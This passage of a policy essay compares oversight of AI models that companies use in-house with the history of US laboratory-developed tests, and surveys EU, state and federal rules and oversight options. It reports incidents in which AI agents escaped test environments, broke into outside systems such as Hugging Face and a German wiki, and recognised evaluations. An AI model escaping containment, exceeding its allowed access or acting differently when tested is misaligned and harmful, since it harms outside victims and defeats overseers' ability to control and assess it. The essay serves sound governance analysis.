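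New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine by itself is a weak deterrent.

### Illinois and the federal bill

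Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. California and New York receive summaries that companies write about themselves, and neither state's law sets up an independent way to check them.

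At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems for scheming and possible loss of control. As written, it would give the government more access than any of the state laws, because developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request.

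The bill covers anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes a company that uses one only to automate its own research. But it defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying with the evaluation programme, so the ban doesn't affect a company that keeps the system in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that such a company could spend years ignoring its duty to take part without the government finding out, unless an employee reported it or the company eventually released the system.

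So the bill is aimed at dangers that are most likely to appear inside a company, but its strongest sanction applies only once a model leaves the company. Some of the AI Office's powers have a similar limit. The Office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but that has no effect on a model that was never placed on that market.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and the federal bill as they stood in January 2026 and found the same three gaps in each.

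One problem is scope, because it can be unclear whether a law covers in-house models at all. This uncertainty has been traced to lawmakers' assumption that a company develops a product and then releases it, which does not fit an AI system that helps build its own successor.

Another gap is that laws tend to require assessments at fixed moments, while internal systems keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, trains it on the company's own code in February, and lets it launch training runs in March. Each change may look minor, but the company now has a much more powerful system than the one it assessed. There may also be no clear point when an internal tool goes from experiment to routine use.

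The EU's code requires a company to reassess a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets more tools or more computing power to run on. This works better than a fixed review schedule. But the company judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. California and New York combine quarterly summaries with triggers that the company writes itself.

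The remaining gap is regulators' lack of information. They usually decide whether a law covers a company before demanding documents, but with in-house models they may need the documents to find out whether the law applies, or even whether the model exists. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and whistleblowers have to recognise the problem and risk their careers.

Later developments have narrowed the information gap the most. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to register, so state officials will know which companies to ask, though the register will not list their internal models. Illinois's auditors may be able to compare a company's statements with its records. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models since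 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, which is too few for the job.

Progress on the other gaps has been slower. No state has defined "extensive" use. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that companies' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This clarifies when the duties apply to a model the Act covers, but not whether the Act covers a model that a company never sells.

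### Europe's planned investigations

The European Commission is likely to be the first regulator to test these questions. Soares reports that the Commission admitted in September that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has since filed a report about another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki incident.

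*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October, the Commission also held a special meeting of its panel of independent AI scientists to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

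*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could start in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The reported investigations do not include Google, although it disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a hacking test.

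Bloomberg's sources hinted at the Commission's theory, saying that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission would then focus on how the company handled the risks of a model it was developing, rather than on the test itself. The theory should work best for a model that the company meant to sell in the EU, because the duty to assess risk would already apply during development. It is weaker for OpenAI's research model, which was never released, and for the internal research model in one of Anthropic's cases.

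Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about what the Commission's AI Office can do about a model that a company is still testing. He described the AI Act as "product legislation". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the legal powers and mainly lacks resources and political support. Benifei helped write the law, so he has a reason to defend it, but he may also know what lawmakers meant.

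Even if the Commission establishes that the law covers in-house models, it is not obvious what it should order a company to do. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of yearly sales, which would hurt whether or not the model was on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned Soares that a company can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit suggested regulators could require measures such as cutting off models' internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

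MLex reported that some lawmakers and legal experts have discussed amending the Act to cover testing explicitly. But in September a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place". The Commission would find it hard to ask for a clearer law without admitting that the current one might not cover the incidents it is looking into.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

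This approach may avoid the arguments over definitions. If the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm, the court will not have to decide whether OpenAI had "deployed" the model or used it "extensively". The state might even benefit from the model still being in testing, since OpenAI chose to run the test with fewer safeguards than it gives its products. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and in this case only after the victim had noticed the break-in and OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

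### Federal attempts to override state laws

State laws are vulnerable because Congress can override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal for federal legislation to replace them.

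An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and states have continued to legislate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed seven months later. If Congress overrode these laws, the effect on in-house models would depend on what it replaced them with. The federal bill's definition of "deploy" would not be an adequate substitute, because California and New York cover in-house models through separate provisions on internal use, not through the word "deploy".

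## How far does the comparison between laboratory tests and AI models hold?

The comparison explains well how products used in-house escape oversight and why it is hard to impose oversight later. It is a poor guide to what a reviewer should measure, because nobody can score a general-purpose model the way a laboratory scores a blood test. Several differences between the two also make the case for external oversight stronger for AI than it was for laboratories.

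| Feature | Laboratory-developed tests | AI models used in-house | Case for external oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects outside | Results reach patients | Code, research and new models reach customers | Stronger |
| Growth in use | Over decades | Over months | Stronger |
| Regulators' knowledge | No list of tests | No list of models | Stronger |
| Disputed legal words | "Device" | "Deploy", "placing on the market" | Unchanged |
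| Regular inspector | CMS, under CLIA | None | Stronger |
| Organisations | About 1,181 | A handful | Stronger |
| Measure of success | Accuracy for one use | No agreed measure | Weaker |
| Changes | Occasional | Continual | Weaker for one-time review |
| Harm from a failure | Usually one patient at a time | Possibly wide and irreversible | Stronger, if the forecasts are right |
| Who loses from delay | Patients who need the test | At first, mainly the developer | Stronger |

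### Effects, reliance and missing lists

A laboratory keeps its test and sends out the result. Similarly, an AI company that keeps a model in-house still sells code that the model wrote and uses the model's research to build its next product. A car maker's design software also stays in-house while shaping what the company sells, but few people want a regulator to inspect that software, because the finished car has to meet safety standards. The case for inspecting an in-house AI model therefore depends on whether anyone checks what it produces.

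For most LDTs, a doctor gets a number and can't easily check it. AI companies' customers can test the software they buy, and some laws impose duties when a company releases a new model. But these checks miss some effects of internal use. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because a company's choices about its own systems affect which public models exist and how soon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed outsiders without producing anything for release.

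The conditions that made exemption seem reasonable have also changed in both fields. The FDA's reasons for leaving laboratories alone weakened over decades. Nobody wrote down the reasons for leaving in-house AI alone, but presumably they included the fact that early language models mostly produced text that an employee read before using it. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months. The laboratory history suggests that heavy reliance makes new rules harder to impose, and AI companies seem to be building up that reliance much faster. But lawmakers have also reacted faster, and California already has a law that covers internal use.

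The newest methods tend to appear in-house first. *Metagenomics for clinical diagnostics* (2019) reported that certified laboratories were already offering tests that sequence all the genetic material in a sample to find the cause of an infection, although the FDA had not validated any of them. AI companies' staff often use a new model before customers do. A regulator that waits for products to go on sale will therefore see the most advanced ones last, if at all.

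Regulators also lack a full list of the tests or models in use. The FDA thought the true number of LDTs might be half or double its estimate. With AI, officials can at least name the main developers, but they can't list the models those developers run internally. Kwon and Casper add that one assessed system can give rise to several variants that then change separately, so it may not be obvious what to count. For both products, the lack of a list makes "there is no evidence of harm" a weak argument. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August, and only after a second search.

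The legal similarity is less useful. Both disputes depend on legal terms that suit products on sale better than products kept in-house. But a term's poor fit is no evidence of whether a product is dangerous. "Device" would have fitted laboratory tests just as poorly if every test had been perfect. The poor fit is a reason to write clearer laws if oversight is justified on other grounds.

### A handful of developers and no inspector

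The most important difference is that laboratories already had a regulator. As Sundling recounts, CLIA responded to negligent and harmful practices at laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s. A major concern was missed diagnoses on Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer. The rules limited staff workloads and required quality controls. The 2024 dispute was therefore about whether to add a second federal regulator. Laboratories' best argument was that CLIA, accreditation and qualified staff already kept tests safe, and AI companies can't make that argument.

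AI companies face some outside scrutiny. They send summaries to state officials, answer requests from the EU's AI Office and sometimes invite researchers in. Illinois's annual audits will be the closest thing to a laboratory inspection, but they don't start until 2028. CLIA requires laboratories to have a qualified director, but no law requires the person in charge of training a frontier model to hold a professional qualification. People who cite the laboratories' exemption to defend lighter treatment of internal AI overlook how much oversight the laboratories still had.

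Oversight should also be easier to organise for AI because there are so few frontier developers. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, enough to assign six to each of six developers, but each person would be responsible for about 33 laboratories if the unit had to oversee 1,181 of them. The argument that small laboratories couldn't afford review also has little force for AI. New York's law, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

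Having so few developers also creates problems. Proficiency testing works partly because many laboratories test the same samples, so a poor laboratory stands out. With six companies, an inspector may not be able to tell whether a result is unusual. Each company also holds secrets that the other five badly want, which makes inspections more sensitive. A regulator would probably have to hire from the companies it oversees, and may come to share their views. These problems are serious, but they seem easier to solve than finding unlisted tests at a thousand laboratories.

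### What counts as working

A reviewer of the blood-protein test described earlier could ask for its sensitivity and specificity, which are meaningful because the test has one purpose. An internal model might write code, design an experiment and manage a server on the same day. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything it may be asked to do, and there is no agreed passing score.

The FDA has run into this problem with medical AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them by deciding that they were substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. To decide this, it compares the intended use, technology and performance of the two products. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images,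 although it gave one such product a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. A frontier model has far more uses than any of these devices.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard called device frameworks "ill equipped" to judge generative AI in clinical practice. They suggested instead treating it more like a human clinician, with supervised practice and regular assessments. Google sells AI, so Patel has an interest in the proposal, but the criticism of the device model seems right.

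Measuring a model is also harder because the model itself may recognise the test, as the Claude models did when Anthropic recreated one of its break-ins. In laboratory testing, it is the staff who often know when a sample comes from a proficiency programme, which was one of the FDA's objections to relying on those scores.

All this weakens the case for a review that ends in a pass or a fail, but it does not justify leaving the judgement to the companies, which have no accepted measure either. Even without such a measure, an outsider can check whether an agent has internet access or whether anyone reads its monitoring alerts.

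One-time approval is also hard to apply to AI models because they keep changing. Laboratories change their tests too, and the FDA's faster reviews of some changes took 30 days. A company that altered an internal system every week would make four more changes during such a review. If it had to wait for each decision, it would either work much more slowly or combine its changes into large batches, which might be harder to check.

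### How harm spreads

Most wrong test results harm one patient, though a bad test can reach many people. The KIF6 heart test probably gave about 56,000 people a misleading result. Because the harm usually arrives case by case, early reports can help protect later patients, which is how the FDA's warnings about biotin were supposed to work.

Reports would help much less if the first serious failure were also the largest. Suppose a bad test is certain to harm 1,000 people, while an AI failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming 10 million. The expected harm is 1,000 people in both cases, but only the test's harms leave time to learn from the first few cases. If AI harms could be this widespread and irreversible, that is a strong reason for outside checks before use.

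The weak point in the comparison is the evidence of harm from AI. Laboratory tests have injured identifiable patients. The known AI incidents have so far involved stolen data and credentials, and the victims could repair most of the damage by rebuilding machines and changing passwords. Loss of control and a hidden concentration of power are still forecasts, though they may be right. Readers who find them far-fetched will think that the laboratories had the more urgent problem.

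The risk of theft is a less speculative difference. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal model may be more capable than any on the market, making it a valuable target for thieves, including foreign governments. Good security is expensive and slows the work, so a company racing its competitors may not invest enough in it. Someone who copied a laboratory's test would reduce the laboratory's income, but would not gain a tool for attacking other people.

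### Who loses if use slows down

Laboratories also argued that review would make some patients lose tests they could not replace. Reviewing internal AI models would cause no obvious equivalent harm. If a company had to wait a month before giving a new model to its engineers, the delay would at first hurt the company and its investors. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, customers could still use the models they already had.

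The public could lose later, because delaying research also delays its results, perhaps including better medicines. Companies under strict rules could also fall behind companies elsewhere. Kwon and Casper warn that an overly broad rule might discourage useful experiments. These losses are real, but each person's share would be small, and no one can name the people affected as transplant doctors can name their patients.

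There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of review by doing less. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, writes in *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* that many developers of electronic medical records left analytical tools out of their software because including them would have triggered premarket review. AI companies might likewise keep their internal systems just below whatever threshold a law sets. That would be partly the aim if the threshold covered something dangerous, such as letting a model start training runs without supervision. If it also covered harmless tools, the loss would be hard to see because those tools would never have been built.

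### Hospital AI is closer to laboratory tests

Others have already used laboratory oversight as a model for AI, but for AI that helps doctors treat patients. Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) argued in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* that existing rules cannot ensure that such tools are safe, effective and fair in patient care, and proposed a framework based on the regulation of clinical laboratories. They also warned, based on laboratory oversight, that the balance between safety and innovation is fragile.

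According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the FDA is set up to evaluate products that usually stay the same, and it does not oversee what happens at the bedside. An AI tool that works in one hospital may fail in another because the patients differ or the hospitals record data differently. For laboratory tests, CLIA deals with this kind of problem by requiring local expertise, regular checks that a test is working and outside review. It also adjusts oversight to risk, requiring little for a pregnancy test and much more for a test for cancer or a heart attack.

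Herman, who runs a hospital laboratory, particularly valued having an accountable person, the laboratory director. CLIA also makes commercial laboratories responsible for the samples they receive, and Herman would extend this responsibility to firms that host clinical AI. The proposal does not specify who would pay, and its supporters expect software vendors to call it too burdensome. Jackson, Sendak and colleagues independently made a similar proposal in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), as a complement to more centralised regulation.

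In 2026, Gottlieb proposed that Congress create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Gottlieb would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

What hospitals are doing shows that a decision is needed. Weissman told Penn LDI that many academic centres are building their own AI and that most consider it exempt from FDA oversight because they think that oversight applies only to firms that market products across state lines. The FDA's early restraint towards laboratories has been explained in much the same way. If hospitals keep building AI on this assumption for another twenty years, Congress or the FDA could face the problem that led the FDA to exempt existing tests from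 premarket review in 2024, with doctors and patients already relying on thousands of tools that nobody outside the hospitals had reviewed.

Clinical AI is closer to laboratory tests than frontier AI is because it usually has a defined job, a known group of patients and an outcome that someone can check. For example, a hospital using a tool that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can compare the warnings with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and calculate sensitivity and specificity as for the blood-protein test. A contributor to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial sepsis tool, as proof that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients. An AI company could not use a similar calculation to find out whether its coding agent is safe to use for a year.

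The institutions around hospital AI also fit the comparison better. A doctor stands between the tool and the patient, the harm usually falls on one person at a time, and CMS already inspects the hospital's laboratory. In its 2026 request for information, CMS asked which AI interpretation of results belongs to the testing process. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* points out that the request settles nothing, but CMS has a programme it could extend. Nobody has an equivalent programme for the internal systems of AI companies.

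The comparison fits some clinical AI better than others. The sepsis tool is probably the best case for a CLIA-style system. A chatbot that summarises doctors' notes is somewhere between that tool and a frontier model, because it can invent or omit facts in countless ways and so shares some of the measurement problem of frontier models.

### Would nuclear power or aviation be a better comparison?

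If the main concern is catastrophe, laboratory tests seem an odd source of lessons. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must give the FDA their trial protocols and results before and during testing. In both industries, oversight starts before a product reaches customers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or their regulation. These works often justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. Those on domestic safety look mainly at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, along with regulators of drugs and finance. They borrow ideas such as oversight throughout a technology's life, including development, and "affirmative safety",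 which requires a developer to show that specified risks stay below agreed limits. Some also recommend reporting accidents and near misses, as in aviation.

A nuclear power company runs its own reactor and sells only the electricity, just as a laboratory runs its own test and sells only the result. Regulators still inspect the reactor, even though it is never sold. Nuclear regulation is therefore a stronger precedent for overseeing in-house AI than the treatment of laboratories, whose exemption lasted partly because each error was small.

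The comparison with nuclear power also has weaknesses. Hatz lists differences that scholars often raise, including that software is hard to detect, that private companies rather than governments lead AI development, and that there is no agreement about AI's risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Nobody can yet calculate how likely a model is to deceive its developers, either, the way an engineer can estimate how likely a pump is to fail. Affirmative safety needs such a calculation, or at least a convincing substitute, so this comparison has the same measurement problem as premarket review of tests.

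*Certified Safe* (2024) defends the comparison with drug approval, arguing that frontier developers follow a standard sequence of steps that matches the checkpoints of approval regulation. This argument was stronger when training, testing and release happened in order. If a company uses an unfinished model to help build the next one, there may be no point at which a regulator can say that development has ended. For internal use, then, the drug comparison has the same problem as the laboratory comparison, which is that the product keeps changing.

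In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who look after hospital AI often made comparisons with transport. One wanted the equivalent of a car service manual, with a check every three months for changes in the data. Aviation is an attractive model because of its record of learning from incidents, but that record depends on a very large number of flights by aircraft of the same approved design. Internal AI systems are few, and may have changed by the time anyone finishes studying an incident.

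The comparisons that Stix and colleagues favoured, such as dangerous pathogens, may best capture the danger itself. A laboratory that holds a pathogen is a risk to its neighbours whether or not it ever sells anything. The history of laboratory tests is more useful for showing what happens when a regulator leaves in-house use alone for a long time without ever deciding to. Nuclear power and aviation show this less clearly. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, so no informal exemption ever developed.

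Hatz similarly argues that a comparison between technologies can be a useful warning even when they are very different, and that the differences may themselves show that a policy would not work. The comparison with laboratories also does not depend on expecting a catastrophe, so someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can still see the problem with unlisted systems, unreported incidents and growing reliance.

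Like the nuclear comparison, though, this one rests on a single historical case. Nobody knows how American laboratory testing would have turned out if the FDA had reviewed in-house tests from 1976. FDA review might have prevented many injuries, or it might have reduced the number of tests available to patients with rare diseases.

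## What kind of external oversight would the laboratory record support?

One historical case can't prove which kind of oversight would work best for AI. But regulators and laboratories tried or proposed a version of almost every kind. Governments have six main options for a model that a company uses before release, listed here from lightest to heaviest:

| Option for an in-house AI model | Closest arrangement for laboratory tests |
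|---|---|
| Company self-governance | The laboratory director signs off the test |
| Exemption with published conditions | The EU's exemption for in-house tests |
| Registration and incident reporting | The early stages of the FDA's 2024 plan |
| Inspection of the organisation | CMS inspections under CLIA |
| Independent review of each major model | Insurers' assessments, which affect payment but not use |
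| Government approval before use | New York's approval of LDTs and the FDA's review of kits |

A government can combine these options, as California already does with self-governance and confidential reports. The lighter options are easier to pass. The think tank CSIS compared US state bills with rules elsewhere in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones based on what companies already do have become law.

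### Company self-governance

Here the company writes the rules for its unreleased model, and its own staff check that people follow them. Stix and colleagues proposed a detailed version in which the company would test a model for scheming before staff could use it, decide who may use it and for what, and set up a team and a board to supervise internal deployment. The company would also share test results with selected government agencies and plan with governments for emergencies. Stix and colleagues addressed this advice to companies because of their study's scope, and said they were not judging where governments should step in.

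Trade associations have been more willing to stop at self-governance. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed California's SB 53 and recommended that companies assess their own risks instead of hiring outside auditors. The largest developers have considered something between self-governance and regulation. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The body would test models "before deployment", which might mean only before release.

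The laboratory evidence counts against relying on this option alone. Laboratories had qualified directors, yet more than half of their applications to New York could not be approved as submitted.

A company can keep control of shutting down its AI systems while an outsider checks that the shutdown controls work. This would address an objection companies may raise, that they know their systems best and can react within seconds, as OpenAI's new shutdown controls are meant to do. No regulator could match that knowledge and speed.

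### An exemption with published conditions

A government could let companies use unreleased models freely as long as they met written conditions. For example, the model might have no internet access and no permission to change training code, and a person might have to review any code it wrote before anyone ran it. A company that wanted to drop a condition would lose the exemption and face heavier oversight.

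Written limits might have kept national laboratory corporations out of the FDA's exemption. The EU's exemption has such limits, but hospitals judge for themselves whether they qualify.

It is hard to choose conditions for oversight that are both relevant and easy to check. Kwon and Casper describe two approaches. A law could apply according to what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This fits the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A law could instead impose further requirements once the total computing power a company uses to run the model passes a threshold. A threshold is easier to verify, but a harmless tool that summarises meetings for 5,000 employees might exceed it while one agent rewriting the training code stayed below it.

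A law could use both, so that a company loses the exemption if it passes the cap or gives the model certain permissions.

### Registration and incident reporting

Under this option, a company could use any model it liked but would have to tell a regulator that the model existed and report certain incidents. This would go further than New York's register, which will list developers but not their models.

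Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that an entry could list the model's tasks and how long it works without human direction, from seconds to days. It would also include the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, the number of employees with access, and the results of attempts to fool the monitoring. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation has made a narrower proposal that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

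The laboratory record most strongly supports listing and reporting requirements. Injury reports exposed biotin interference in test kits, and listing and reporting would have made up only about 5 percent of the yearly cost of the FDA's full policy for laboratory-developed tests.

Industry's main complaint is about confidentiality. When California's legislators were finishing SB 53, the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called quarterly summaries on internal use "unnecessary". In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. Legislators had already made them confidential and limited access to officials who need them.

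Charnock and colleagues would go further, giving the public general descriptions and reserving the details for regulators or outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. They concede that this can't protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator discovers a bad practice, but that is a poor reason to keep the details from regulators.

Critics also fear that a register will turn into a licensing system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this happened in China, where officials began withholding approval until satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. A law can reduce this risk by making registration take effect as soon as the company files, so officials have no approval to withhold.

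### Inspection of the organisation

Inspectors would look at how a company handles its models in general, without approving individual models. They could check which systems an agent can reach, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and whether staff follow the company's published rules.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version in which independent assessors would have access similar to an employee's, work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. The researchers would start by assessing the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether the models behave as intended. They say chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments. Short visits have already been useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, David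 Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

CLIA's record is mixed. Its inspectors acted on Theranos only after insiders had spoken out. They also don't check clinical validity, but a similar gap would matter less for AI, because many of the 2026 failures were lapses in practice, such as unmonitored tests and test environments connected to the internet. An inspector could notice these without knowing how to prove that a model is safe.

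Officials who want rules on human control need this kind of access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that AI must remain under human direction, but nobody outside a company can tell whether its own agents are under human direction.

The Business Software Alliance doubted that enough competent auditors existed. It said businesses had few established ways to choose an auditor, and that auditors had no common standards and would need access to trade secrets. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. But OpenAI, a member of the alliance, calls for annual independent audits of large developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

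Because there are only about five frontier companies, the government could also do the auditing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests in a commentary on OpenAI's plan that this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. If private firms do the auditing, AI companies may look for the most lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

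Inspectors would also depend on people willing to talk to them. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so those protections don't cover the outside testers most likely to see a problem first.

### Independent review of each major model

An outside expert would examine each new model that was much more capable than the last and publish an opinion. The company would still decide whether to use it.

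Developers have proposed versions of this, but their proposals leave gaps for internal models. Anthropic would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than those they sell. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review of it. But a company could use a model internally for five months and release it before the next report was due. OpenAI would have certified assessors periodically examine highly capable internal models, but its plan requires a government evaluation only before public release.

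*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, avoids this gap by calling for a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would write the report, so an outside reviewer would still have to check it.

New York's reviewers helped a laboratory fix its cytomegalovirus test, which shows how useful a good review can be. But they knew what the test was supposed to detect, and companies have no equivalent target for a general model. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

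European industry groups used a similar argument against the EU's Code of Practice. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, said there were few qualified assessors and that reports written before training finished would be misleading. CCIA Europe (2024), a technology trade association, complained that a draft of the code had revived mandatory outside assessment after lawmakers had rejected it.

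These are good reasons not to ask a reviewer for a score or a pass mark. A reviewer could still examine the company's argument that the model is safe and point out, for example, that it depends on tests the model can recognise. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new AI rules but calls it practical, at least in principle, to evaluate internal models before they help build their successors. Lorica worries about who would set the criteria. Laboratories faced the same question, and under the federal approach each one set its own criteria for clinical validity.

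### Government approval before internal use

The strictest option would bar staff from using a model until a regulator approved it. The public version of this idea is an "FDA for AI". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said new models should prove safe before release "just like an FDA drug". Hassett was talking about public release, so even this plan would not have covered internal use.

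The order that President Trump signed the next month ruled out mandatory review. According to an article in Just Security, the order still creates a government benchmark for judging when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. Officials have also delayed releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration allowed a wider one.

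Opponents mostly cite delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it was available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and chest pain until 1978. The article attributes thousands of deaths a year to delays with drugs of this type. Opponents also worry about politics, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an approval agency to punish companies the government dislikes.

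The objection that review causes delay is weaker for internal use than for laboratory tests, because no patient is waiting for a company's coding agent. But if models now improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a 30-day wait holds up as much progress as a 60-day wait used to. To address the concern about politics, Anthropic suggests limiting an agency to a fixed list of violations and requiring it to go to court for any penalty.

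Critics also warn that regulation could let rivals get ahead. The Business Software Alliance predicted that SB 53 could stifle development in California while it continued elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes two opponents of AI licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who think licensing could end America's lead in computing. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports a similar worry from Google's Kent Walker, who promised to sign the code but said it could slow AI in Europe.

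The danger of falling behind China is a good reason to avoid long reviews, but it doesn't justify avoiding inspections, because inspectors could check how well a company protects its unreleased models. A Chinese group would gain far more from stealing an unreleased American model than from a few weeks' delay.

The laboratory record supports approval least of the six options. Review came too late to cover most existing tests and delayed useful ones early in the pandemic. It also exposed bad tests, but only because the FDA could say what a good test should do. AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it thinks FDA-style checks suit particular uses of AI better than general models, because nobody can list a general model's possible harms in advance.

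Approval before internal use would also have come too late for the break-ins of 2026, since all the known ones happened during testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a lighter alternative that has the same problem. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use the version only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. This would give testers time without requiring a regulator to decide whether the version is safe, but the tests themselves can cause harm if containment is poor.

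### What to write into the law

Whichever option lawmakers choose, they should put authority over internal use in the statute itself. The FDA lost its Texas case on laboratory tests over the meaning of "device", a dispute that a few words in the law would have prevented. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so nobody has to argue about whether "deployment" includes internal use.

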